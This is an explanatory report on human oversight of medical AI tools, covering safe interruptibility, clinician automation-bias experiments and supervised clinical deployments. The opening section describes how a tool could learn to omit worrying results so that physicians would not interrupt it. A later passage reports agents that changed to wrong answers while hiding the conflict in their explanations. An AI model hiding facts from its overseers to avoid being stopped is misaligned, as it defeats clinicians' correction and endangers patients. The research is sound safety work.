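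Whether forced stops distort what an agent learns depends on the learning method. Q-learning estimates the value of an action by assuming that the agent will make the best available choice next, so a forced stop does not distort the estimate. Sarsa, a related method, uses the choice that actually followed, including forced stops, so it learns that actions leading to a stop end badly. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and that a simple change can make Sarsa safely interruptible too. *AI Safety Gridworlds* adds that policy-gradient methods, which developers commonly use to train language models, are not safely interruptible without modification. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that a designer can add a stop to any agent, but doing so may change what the agent learns.

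In medicine, the risk could arise if a developer trains the next version of a tool on hospital records, rewarding completed renewals and counting every stopped one as a failure. The next version could then learn to leave worrying results out of its summaries, because physicians who do not see a high potassium result do not stop the renewal. This risk is an inference from the theory, and these papers do not report it occurring in a clinic.

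The theory also fits medicine imperfectly. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designer has already specified the task correctly, so the agent has nothing to learn from the interruption itself. But a physician who stops a renewal has often found a mistake, and the tool should learn from it that a potassium of 6.1 rules out lisinopril. To teach the tool about the mistake but not the interruption, developers could have clinicians judge whether each order was right without knowing whether anybody had stopped it, and train on that judgement. Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the stopped cases from the training data instead is likely to introduce a bias of its own, and in a clinic it would remove many of the patients for whom the tool did worst. When a new version arrives, the hospital can rerun the cases in which physicians stopped the old one and check that the summaries still show the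 facts that led them to stop it.

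## Experiments in which clinicians review wrong AI output

Researchers measure how often clinicians notice an AI tool's mistakes by showing them faulty output. Some use errors the tool really made, while others plant errors so that there are enough to count. In both kinds of experiment, clinicians often accept the wrong output. It is harder to tell how often the tool misled them, because clinicians sometimes make the same mistakes on their own.

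### Pathologists and a tool's own mistakes

In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a model that reads slides of lung tissue. Eight pathologists diagnosed the same 658 cases twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the model's prediction on the screen and once without it, in random order. The tasks included telling cancer from benign tissue during an operation and working out where a tumour had spread from. Across 5,264 pairs of readings, the pathologists were right 83.2% of the time alone and 91.7% with the model. Their median time per case fell from 95 to 76 seconds with the model.

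The displayed prediction was wrong in 120 readings (2.3%), from 15 cases each read by eight pathologists. The pathologists reached the right diagnosis in 26 of those readings (21.7%) and gave the model's wrong answer in 93 (77.5%). The second figure overstates automation bias, because in 81 of the 93 readings the same pathologist had also been wrong without the model. The other 12 changed from a correct diagnosis to the model's error.

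The slides that the model got wrong were hard for people too. Without AI, the pathologists could have been right in at most 39 of the 120 readings: the 12 they later got wrong, the 26 they got right with the model, and the one remaining reading. That is at most 33%, compared with 83.2% over all the cases. The model therefore did not cause most of the errors it shared with the pathologists. This is still a problem for oversight, because a reviewer is least useful when the tool tends to fail on cases the reviewer would also get wrong.

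If the pathologists were right in at most 39 of these readings without AI, the 12 changed readings mean that they lost about three in ten of their correct diagnoses when the model showed them a wrong one. Some of the 12 might have changed anyway, since pathologists can read a difficult slide differently on different days. Nobody in the trial read the cases twice without AI, so the size of that effect is unknown.

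Pathologists in the trial also misdiagnosed cases that the model got right. The model's prediction was correct in 97.7% of readings, but pathologists who could see it were correct in only 91.7%. They made roughly 350 wrong diagnoses when the prediction was correct, more than three times as many as when it was wrong. In this trial, getting pathologists to accept more of the correct predictions could have prevented more errors than teaching them to distrust the tool. That may not hold for a less accurate model, and the trial took place at one institution.

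In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate. In about 7% of consultations, wrong AI advice led the expert to change a judgement that had been correct. Reviews of earlier studies in other specialties reported rates of 6% to 11%.

A numerical answer also lets researchers measure partial influence. A common measure is the weight of advice,

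(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

The weight a pathologist gives to AI advice ranges from 0, which means ignoring it, to 1, which means adopting it completely. If the pathologist's first estimate is 30%, the AI's estimate is 50% and the pathologist settles on 40%, the weight is 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate.

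Giving equal weight to two independent estimates is often sensible, so this influence becomes a fault when the expert gives a bad estimate as much weight as a good one. The experts in this study relied on the AI more under time pressure. Time pressure did not make wrong advice overturn correct judgements more often, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth. Experts with more experience or more confidence in their unaided estimates relied on the AI less. The reading with AI always came second, so practice may explain some of the overall improvement.

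### Doctors given faulty advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had all taken a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

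Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9% for physicians given error-free advice and 73.3% for those given the faulty set, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other group. These averages include the three cases in which both groups received good advice. If the planted errors affected only the cases that contained them, they lowered reasoning scores on those cases by about 28 points after adjustment.

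The trial had no group working without AI, so its results cannot separate two possible causes of the fall. Some physicians may have abandoned a correct diagnosis because of wrong advice, and so done worse than they would have without the tool. Others may never have found the diagnosis alone, so they missed only the help that correct advice would have given them.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that did include a baseline. Correct AI advice helped them greatly, while wrong advice pushed their accuracy significantly below the baseline. Wrong advice can therefore do harm, although the Pakistani trial probably overstates how much worse it is than having no advice.

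### Drafts that a doctor edits

Reviewing an AI draft differs from making a diagnosis with AI advice because a mistake in the draft reaches the patient unless the doctor corrects it. The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary for clinicians, describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit and "send." Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions.

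On average, the 20 physicians missed two thirds of the four faulty drafts. Each faulty draft was missed by at least 13 physicians, and only one physician corrected all four. Yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use. A hospital that judged its oversight by asking reviewers whether they trusted the tool would have learned very little about the errors they missed.

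The physicians caught about a third of the faulty drafts, close to the 30% assumed for 36-second reviews in the invented clinic. Four drafts are too few for a precise estimate, and some errors are much easier to spot than others. The study also had no group of physicians writing replies from scratch, so it does not show whether patients would have received better replies without AI. A busy physician writing alone might also have failed to tell a patient to seek urgent care.

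Human review sometimes works much better. *For the record*, a review of tools that turn speech into clinical notes, cites a study in which human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech-recognition mistakes may be easier to see, since a misheard drug name can make a sentence absurd. Omissions are harder to find, according to the paper, because the reader has to recognise what is missing. Thorough editing also takes time, and clinicians in one simulation spent an average of 4.5 minutes on each draft note.

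### Earlier experiments on images

Experiments on wrong computer advice began long before language models. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites a study of computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. In that study, the software raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points among the readers who were worst at telling cancer from healthy tissue, but lowered it by 14.5 points among the six who were best. An average over all readers can hide both effects.

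*Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed these suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first 10 were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

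| Experience of the radiologist | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists were misled less, but even the most experienced group rated more than half of the mammograms incorrectly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. As in the Pakistani trial, the table compares performance with wrong advice to performance with correct advice, so it does not show how much worse the readers did than they would have without AI.

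The label "AI" may matter less than the advice itself. In an earlier experiment that Roy and colleagues describe, clinicians received advice written by people, some of it labelled as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy whichever label it had. Telling clinicians to be suspicious of AI in particular may therefore only partly address the problem, because people give weight to an answer they are given.

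In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether clinicians could catch biased AI advice if the tool showed them what the advice was based on. Their randomised study used written cases and an AI whose recommendations were systematically wrong in certain ways. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) summarise the study in *AI Consilium*, reporting that the biased advice lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy and that visual explanations did not eliminate the harm.

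### Whether better explanations help

Language models can give explanations in words, which a clinician can compare with the case more easily than a coloured region on an image. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested three formats for GPT-4's output. The study asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases, each with a short description and a CT or MRI image. A control group had no AI output. The others saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's errors in the output.

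Step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over the control group. The other two formats made no statistically significant difference. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning gave its wrong diagnosis in 30.4% of readings, about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. Those who saw the ranked list gave its wrong first choice in 63.3% to 80.0% of readings, depending on whether the explanation was sound. This is surprising, since doctors use such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. Radiologists who see a list may assume that someone has already weighed the alternatives.

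Part of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning probably came from more accurate answers. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, 75% when it gave a single diagnosis, and 65% for the first item when it gave a ranked list. Step-by-step reasoning still did better after statistical adjustment for these differences, but its advantage was no longer significant in cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. The experiment is a good reason to avoid the ranked list in this form, but weaker evidence that reading a model's reasoning helps doctors catch its mistakes.

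A written explanation can also hide a mistake. Roy and colleagues gave AI agents false findings about medical images that the agents had already read correctly. Agents that switched to the wrong answer almost never mentioned the conflict in their explanations, and often cited details of the image to support the new answer. A clinician who read only the final explanation would have seen no sign that the agent had changed its answer.

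### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

If seeing an AI's answer influences clinicians' judgement, one remedy is to have them decide first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared the two orders with 70 US physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other diagnosed each written case first, then pasted their answer into the system and reviewed its response. In both groups, the AI could then list where the two analyses agreed and disagreed, and criticise each diagnosis.

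Physicians scored 85% when the AI went first, 82% when they went first, and 75% with conventional resources alone. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, the group that saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

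This does not settle whether it is safer for physicians to decide before or after seeing the AI's response. The responses contained no planted errors, and the AI alone averaged 87%, so its influence usually helped physicians. Deciding first should help most when the AI is wrong, but it was wrong too rarely here to test this well. Deciding first also did not prevent the AI from making some answers worse. Among physicians who did so, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's response and fell in 12 (about 8%).

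The physician's opinion also influenced the AI when the physician went first. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician went first, compared with 3% when the AI did. The AI appeared to follow the physician's opinion despite instructions to ignore it. Roy and colleagues saw a similar effect in their small pilot. The strongest of four Claude models abandoned a correct answer in 10 of 13 cases when a false finding was presented as a radiologist's statement, but in 1 of 13 when it came from a software tool. The way the model received the finding also differed, so the radiologist's authority may not explain the whole gap.

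A second opinion offers little protection if it is influenced by the first. To avoid this, software could have the AI analyse the case and store its answer before receiving the clinician's view, and have the clinician commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. Everett and colleagues' trial did not test this arrangement. The extra time might be modest for a difficult diagnosis, since physicians who went first took on average 57 seconds longer per case, a difference that was not statistically significant. But an extra minute per draft would be a large burden for someone approving 200 routine drafts.

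### Confidence displays, friction and training

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a warning display in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted errors in the advice for three. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The researchers averaged the numerical ratings from three language models of different families. Physicians with the display scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without it, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

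This is the most promising remedy here because it directs physicians' attention to particular cases instead of asking them to doubt everything. But planted errors may make the display look better than it would be in use. A researcher inserted the mistakes into ChatGPT's advice, so the other three models had no particular reason to share them. Models may share real errors, especially if they learned from similar material, and the traffic light could then be green for a wrong answer. A test with ChatGPT's own mistakes would measure how often this happens. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light, since physicians saw both or neither.

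Deliberate friction has some experimental support too. In one design for X-rays, the reader sees the AI's advice beside similar past cases, including one that the AI got wrong. In user studies, friction of this general kind reduced radiologists' misplaced reliance on AI without an unacceptable loss of performance. Those studies concern reading images, so they do not show whether a pause before signing an order would help a physician catch a wrong dose. Friction can also discourage people from accepting correct advice, and failing to accept it was the larger source of error in the lung pathology trial.

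Training alone has a weak record. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had spent 20 hours learning about AI and still did much worse with faulty advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. Practice with realistic errors, after which clinicians find out what they missed, may be more useful than general warnings. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a similar pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on the strengths and limits of AI and then worked with a chatbot in a custom-built application. A hospital could run similar sessions using past errors from the tool its staff use.

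### What transfers to a clinic

Error rates in the experiments ranged from about 2% to 50%, and their comparison groups answer different questions.

| Experiment | Share of AI outputs that were wrong | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, lung slides | 2.3%, the model's own errors | The same pathologist with and without AI |
| Biro and colleagues, patient messages | 22% (4 of 18) | Nothing, only whether physicians corrected the drafts |
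| Spitzer and colleagues, radiology cases | 20% to 35%, the model's own errors | Radiologists with different explanations or no AI |
| Dratsch and colleagues, mammograms | 30% (12 of 40), planted | The same reader with right and wrong suggestions |
| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | 50% (3 of 6) for the group with faulty advice, planted | Physicians with faulty and error-free advice |
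| *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* | 50% (3 of 6), planted | Physicians with and without the warning display |

A high error rate in an experiment overstates how many patients a good tool would harm. In the lung pathology trial, pathologists gave up a correct diagnosis for the model's wrong one in only 0.2% of readings, mainly because the model was seldom wrong. But a high error rate may also make mistakes easier to catch, because a physician who notices one has a reason to check the next recommendation. Clinicians might therefore catch a smaller share of errors in practice than in an experiment, even if fewer errors reach patients.

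Written cases also differ from patients, because the physician cannot ask another question or repeat the examination. In a clinic, a new symptom or a worried relative might reveal the mistake. However, the Pakistani trial allowed an average of 12.5 minutes per case, far longer than many physicians could spend checking a routine draft. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) came closer to practice with a voice-based assistant that advised physicians during simulated visits, although the patients were still virtual. They set out to measure overreliance as well as accuracy.

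Participants also know researchers are watching. Everett and colleagues reminded their physicians that the AI could be wrong and encouraged them to challenge it, which probably made them more careful than usual. But the lack of real consequences could make participants less careful, since no patient suffers from a wrong answer and nobody has to explain it to a family. Because these influences work in opposite directions, a hospital cannot predict its own catch rate just by adjusting an experimental one up or down.

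Researchers need to know what a clinician would have decided without a tool to separate the errors it causes from those the clinician would have made anyway. Rosbach and colleagues counted only answers that were right before the AI advice and wrong after it. This measures the effect of misleading advice better than the share of wrong outputs that clinicians match, though it still includes clinicians who would have changed their answers without the advice. An experiment could estimate how often this happens by having some clinicians read the same cases twice without AI. For drafted messages, one group could write replies from scratch while another edits AI drafts, with reviewers judging both sets without knowing which began as AI drafts.

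## Trials of AI systems working under a supervising clinician

An experiment with planted errors tests only whether a clinician accepts or rejects an AI tool's output. A hospital also has to decide when the clinician reviews the tool's work, how long they have, and what they can do about a mistake. Several teams have tested complete supervision arrangements, with actors or real patients. The AI tools mostly performed well, but it is much less clear how much the supervising clinicians added, because few of the studies compared the same tool's work with and without a supervisor.

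### g-AMIE: a physician edits and authorises

Google's g-AMIE takes a patient's history but leaves medical advice to a physician, who reviews its draft note and message later. Vedadi and colleagues designed the review screen with ten outpatient physicians. The screen shows the patient's main complaint at the top, the transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the message on the right. The note has four parts: what the patient reported, measurements and test results, the likely diagnoses, and the plan.

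To test the arrangement, the team had actors play patients in 60 written scenarios by text chat. Half the scenarios involved conditions that physician assistants are expected to handle independently under British guidance, and the rest involved other conditions. The actors went through each scenario once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the human clinicians had to take a history, withhold advice, and draft a note and message. Twenty primary care physicians with more experience then reviewed the drafts without knowing who had done the interview, and independent physicians rated the drafts before and after this review.

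g-AMIE withheld advice in 90.0% of its conversations, about as often as the nurse practitioners and physician assistants (91.7%) and more often than the physicians (71.7%). In the reviewed cases, the right diagnosis was at the top of the list in 81.7% of scenarios with g-AMIE, 63.3% with the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and 53.3% with the physicians. Vedadi and colleagues caution against reading this as a ranking of professions. Physicians are used to giving advice as they go, and none of the clinicians had trained for interviews by text.

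The overseeing physicians accepted g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios. This acceptance rate could mislead a hospital about quality, because the independent raters found the overseer's decision appropriate in only half of g-AMIE's scenarios. In 43.3% they thought the overseer had not edited the message appropriately, and in 6.7% that there was too little information.

The overseers' edits improved the AI's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 scenarios, worsened them in 13 (21.7%), and left them about the same in 43. Edits to human drafts helped more often, improving the diagnoses in 12 of the physicians' scenarios and 10 of those by nurse practitioners and physician assistants. A strong draft leaves less room for improvement and more for damage, so chance alone would produce some of this difference. The difference also fits the earlier calculation, in which a reviewer who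 improves a weak tool's results makes a more accurate tool's results worse.

But one of the most common edits was to add advice about when to seek urgent care, which a rating of the diagnosis doesn't measure. The overseers also consistently corrected invented details, which appeared about as often in g-AMIE's notes as in those written by humans. Such details can affect the diagnosis, as in one case where g-AMIE left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, then gave its absence as a reason to think an inflamed gallbladder less likely. Other edits only shortened g-AMIE's long notes, for example by removing its reasons for a diagnosis, and the raters may have marked the shorter versions down. Edits tended to improve the follow-up plan but make the choice of tests worse.

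Seven of the overseers said in interviews that editing was mentally demanding, partly because they were writing for the patient, the next clinician and the billing department at once. They could send a message or request another consultation from the screen, but some would have preferred to phone the patient, order a blood test or call an ambulance. In the terms used earlier, they had the knowledge to see a problem but limited causal power to deal with it. Nobody had trained them for the task, so practice might improve the results, as might a better screen.

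Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. However, the overseers declined to send the message in 4 of the 60 scenarios, and if each of those patients needed a full consultation, the saving would fall to about a third. The saving may also be smaller compared with an ordinary visit, because typed consultations are slow.

### The AMIE clinic study: a physician watches live

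In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested a version of AMIE at a primary care clinic in Boston between April and November 2025. One hundred adults with urgent care appointments chatted with it by text up to five days before their visit. Unlike g-AMIE, this version told patients about possible diagnoses, phrased as topics to raise at the appointment. Each patient shared their screen over a video call with one of seven internal medicine physicians, who watched the whole chat with camera and microphone off.

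The supervisor had to stop the chat if there was an immediate risk that the patient would harm themselves or someone else, if the AI caused significant distress, if the supervisor saw a potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to end the session. After every chat, the supervisor talked to the patient, answered questions and corrected any errors. The clinician who then saw the patient received the transcript and a summary.

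No supervisor stopped a chat, but on three occasions a supervisor commented on the content of a chat, either during it or at the end. One asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, one explained when to seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE, which had described a past operation as a future one. These comments did not count as stops, although the first two raised the kind of safety issue that a supervisor is there to address.

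In 90% of cases, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the one in the patient's chart eight weeks later. Raters who did not know the source judged AMIE's diagnoses and plans about as good overall as the clinicians', but found the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians had an advantage, since they could examine the patient and read AMIE's transcript.

### What no stops in 100 chats can show

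A run of 100 chats without a stop is short, so it offers limited reassurance. If the chats are independent and *p* is the true share that would lead to a stop, the chance of seeing no stops in 100 chats is (1 − *p*)^100.

| True share of chats that would lead to a stop | Chance of no stops in 100 chats |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 61% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 2% | 13% |
| 3% | 5% |
| 5% | 0.6% |

By the usual convention, a result rules out any rate that would have produced it less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)^100 = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 2.95%, so the Boston result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, a group of clinics that ran 10,000 such chats a year would have about 300 that a supervisor ought to stop. Lowering the upper limit to one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 chats without a stop.

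Even the 3% limit is favourable to the system. The software had become slow after 50 chats, so the team replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. With no stops in 50 chats, the rate for each model taken separately could be as high as 5.8%. The calculation also counts only the stops that supervisors made, and they may have missed chats that should have been stopped. If they would have recognised only half of such chats, the limit for the full 100 doubles to about 6%. The conversation afterwards may also have reduced the number of stops, because a supervisor who saw a mistake could wait a few minutes and correct it then.

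The result also does not apply to all patients. The study excluded pregnant patients and people with mental health complaints, and clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, so the situations most likely to trigger a stop seldom arose. Participants also knew somebody was watching, and Brodeur and colleagues think this probably discouraged them from challenging AMIE with things they had read online. Such challenges can lead a model to give worse answers.

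Stopping a chat remains untested, so nobody knows how quickly the seven physicians would have stepped in, whether they would have agreed on when to do so, or how a patient would react to a chat that broke off halfway through a list of worrying diagnoses. A team could test the supervisors by including actors among the patients, with scripts that meet one of the four criteria, and measuring how many of those chats the supervisors stop and how quickly.

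Live watching also takes the most time of any form of oversight in these studies. Supervisors reported that older patients often needed a long time, and some patients needed help with passwords and screen sharing before they could start. The clinic's other check, having the treating clinician read AMIE's transcript or summary before the appointment, took less time but was less reliable. In 16 of the 60 surveys that treating clinicians completed, they had not had a chance to read either. For those patients, the supervisor's talk after the chat was probably the only direct check on what AMIE had told them.

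### Mo: a doctor rates each reply within 15 minutes

The French health insurer Alan has run a chat service since 2020 in which members ask a doctor medical questions. In 2024 it added Mo, an assistant built on several language models. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté et al., 2024) describes how general practitioners supervise it. Patients choose whether to start with Mo or wait for a doctor. Mo's replies go straight to the patient, and a doctor must rate each one within 15 minutes. If a reply gets the lowest rating, it is hidden from the patient and the doctor must take over. The doctor can also stop Mo at any time, and Mo never resumes the conversation. When Mo finishes, the doctor reads the whole exchange and writes to the patient to confirm the advice or add to it.

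Alan's supervision of Mo combines live monitoring with later review. It handles interruption better than many designs because a stopped chat already has a doctor assigned to it, so the patient doesn't have to wait for somebody to notice. Alan introduced Mo in stages, much as medicine gradually extends trust to trainees. It offered Mo first to its own employees, then to a small share of members under specially chosen doctors, and finally to half its members once all the service's doctors had trained. Supervision did not loosen, however, since a doctor still had to rate every message.

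Over three weeks in autumn 2024, members started 1,566 conversations while Mo was active. Mo classed 640 of them as outside its scope and left them to people, because they concerned insurance or administration or showed signs of mental distress. 298 patients completed a conversation with Mo. The doctors rated 45 of Mo's 1,265 messages (3.6%) as poor and hid 3. They found potentially dangerous inaccuracies in one conversation, but judged no conversation dangerous overall and rated 95% of them good or excellent.

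Doctors hid only three messages, but this shows that they used their power to intervene during ordinary service, which the Boston study could not show. Lizée and colleagues report that none of the three messages caused harm.

Doctors had up to 15 minutes to rate each of Mo's messages, but a typical conversation could be over in five or six. Mo answered almost at once, patients replied after a median of 1.1 minutes, and each conversation had about four Mo messages. A doctor who followed the chat closely could act sooner, but one who used the full 15 minutes would often be reviewing a finished conversation. The delay hardly matters for a question about a rash. It would matter more if Mo told somebody with chest pain to rest at home, although the doctor could then phone the patient.

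The doctors who supervised Mo also graded it, so if a doctor overlooked a wrong statement, the message was counted as good. The study included a randomised comparison, but it measured patients' experience, and only a fifth of eligible conversations received a rating. Patients offered Mo gave an average satisfaction score of 4.58 out of 5, compared with 4.42 for those who saw only doctors. Alan funded the study and employs most of the team.

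### AI Consult: software checks the clinician

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, reversed the usual roles by having a language model check clinicians' work for mistakes through a tool named AI Consult. The clinicians still make every decision, so oversight means judging whether an alert justifies changing the plan. Most are clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns. Many clinical officers in Kenya have no senior colleague to consult.

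*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes software that checks a patient's record as the clinician fills it in. When the clinician moves on from a field, such as the diagnosis or the list of medicines, the software sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. If the model finds no problem, a green tick appears. A moderate concern produces a yellow bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. A serious concern produces a red pop-up, which is a soft stop: the clinician must acknowledge it before continuing but can leave the decision unchanged.

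Penda needed several attempts to get the timing right. An earlier version waited for the clinician to ask for advice, and clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda then tried checking the record when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan, and taking it back was awkward. Penda avoided this by checking each field as the clinician finished it. Once the clinics began using the tool, slow responses made the advice late again, so engineers reworked the software until it responded in under three seconds on average.

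In early 2025 Penda gave the tool to about half its clinicians and ran it silently for the rest, covering nearly 40,000 visits. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who could see the alerts. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

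The software also ran silently for clinicians without the tool, so Korom and colleagues could see what clinicians would have done without it. They measured the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. At first it was 35–40% in both groups, so the alerts were changing very little. Penda then made the software more reliable, appointed an experienced user in each clinic to help the others, and showed clinicians how they compared with their colleagues. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it. A hospital that installed the same software without the coaching might have seen much less benefit.

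Two patients died after the software raised red alerts. One was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, for whom several red alerts had recommended oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Red alerts did not appear reliably that early in the roll-out, and Penda could not establish whether the clinician saw them. The other was a young adult with chest pain in the comparison group, where the software ran silently and clinicians were not shown its alerts. In its review, Penda judged that heeding the alerts might have prevented both deaths. It found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm, but three in which the tool failed to suggest a safer course.

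The reviewing physicians worked from the written record, and the tool encouraged clinicians to write longer notes, so better notes could make the care look better than it was. A later trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, dealt with this by following the patients. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool between April and July 2025. An expert panel decided which patients had a treatment failure within 14 days.

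Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. The two groups of clinicians saw quite different numbers of patients at some clinics, and after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (95% confidence interval, 45% lower to 8% higher). The trial therefore does not demonstrate a benefit, though it does not rule out a useful one. Few patients at these clinics get worse within two weeks whatever the clinician does, so any improvement is hard to detect.

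Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to find the diagnosis, treatment plan and notes satisfactory when the clinician had used the tool. Consultations took a median of 11 minutes in both groups, so the extra three minutes in the earlier study may be avoidable. The language model cost about four US cents per patient, not counting the staff who built, monitored and promoted the tool. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes the tool as safe, and an independent review linked none of the trial's 33 hospitalisations and deaths to it.

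Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinician named Njeri credits the tool with helping her catch a child's condition that she would otherwise have missed. She referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis and started medication. A 14-day measure may not capture a case like this, because a child with a slowly progressing illness can feel no worse two weeks after a missed diagnosis.

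The trial also provides rare evidence of how clinicians respond to advice during real visits. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and found the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918, and somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Clinicians followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered only 284 of these decisions justified. In at least 484 of the other 716, clinicians had followed the advice, mostly only in part. The main problem in this trial was the reverse of automation bias, since the advice was usually good and clinicians acted on too little of it.

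Practical problems may explain this. Clinicians in the earlier study complained that the tool suggested drugs the clinic did not stock, changed its recommendations during a visit, and kept warning about injections even after they had recorded that the patient could not keep tablets down. A panel reading the record later may not know that the pharmacy was out of a drug or that the patient could not afford a test.

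### The Swedish mammography trial: AI decides how many radiologists read a scan

Sweden's MASAI trial compared AI-supported mammography screening with standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). According to Lund University, the AI marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score, which helped decide whether one or two of them read it. The trial covered 105,915 women who joined between April 2021 and December 2022, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

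The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which Gommers and colleagues define as breast cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of the last one. HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 women compared with 93. The team showed, as it had set out to, that the new arrangement was no worse than two readers. The difference of about 11 women is too small to establish that it was better on this measure.

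Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports. Among women with extremely dense breasts, whose scans are harder to read, the figures were 71.1% and 60%. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, according to cancer.fr, so the extra detection did not come from calling back more healthy women. Earlier results from the trial, cited in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, showed 44% less screen-reading work for radiologists.

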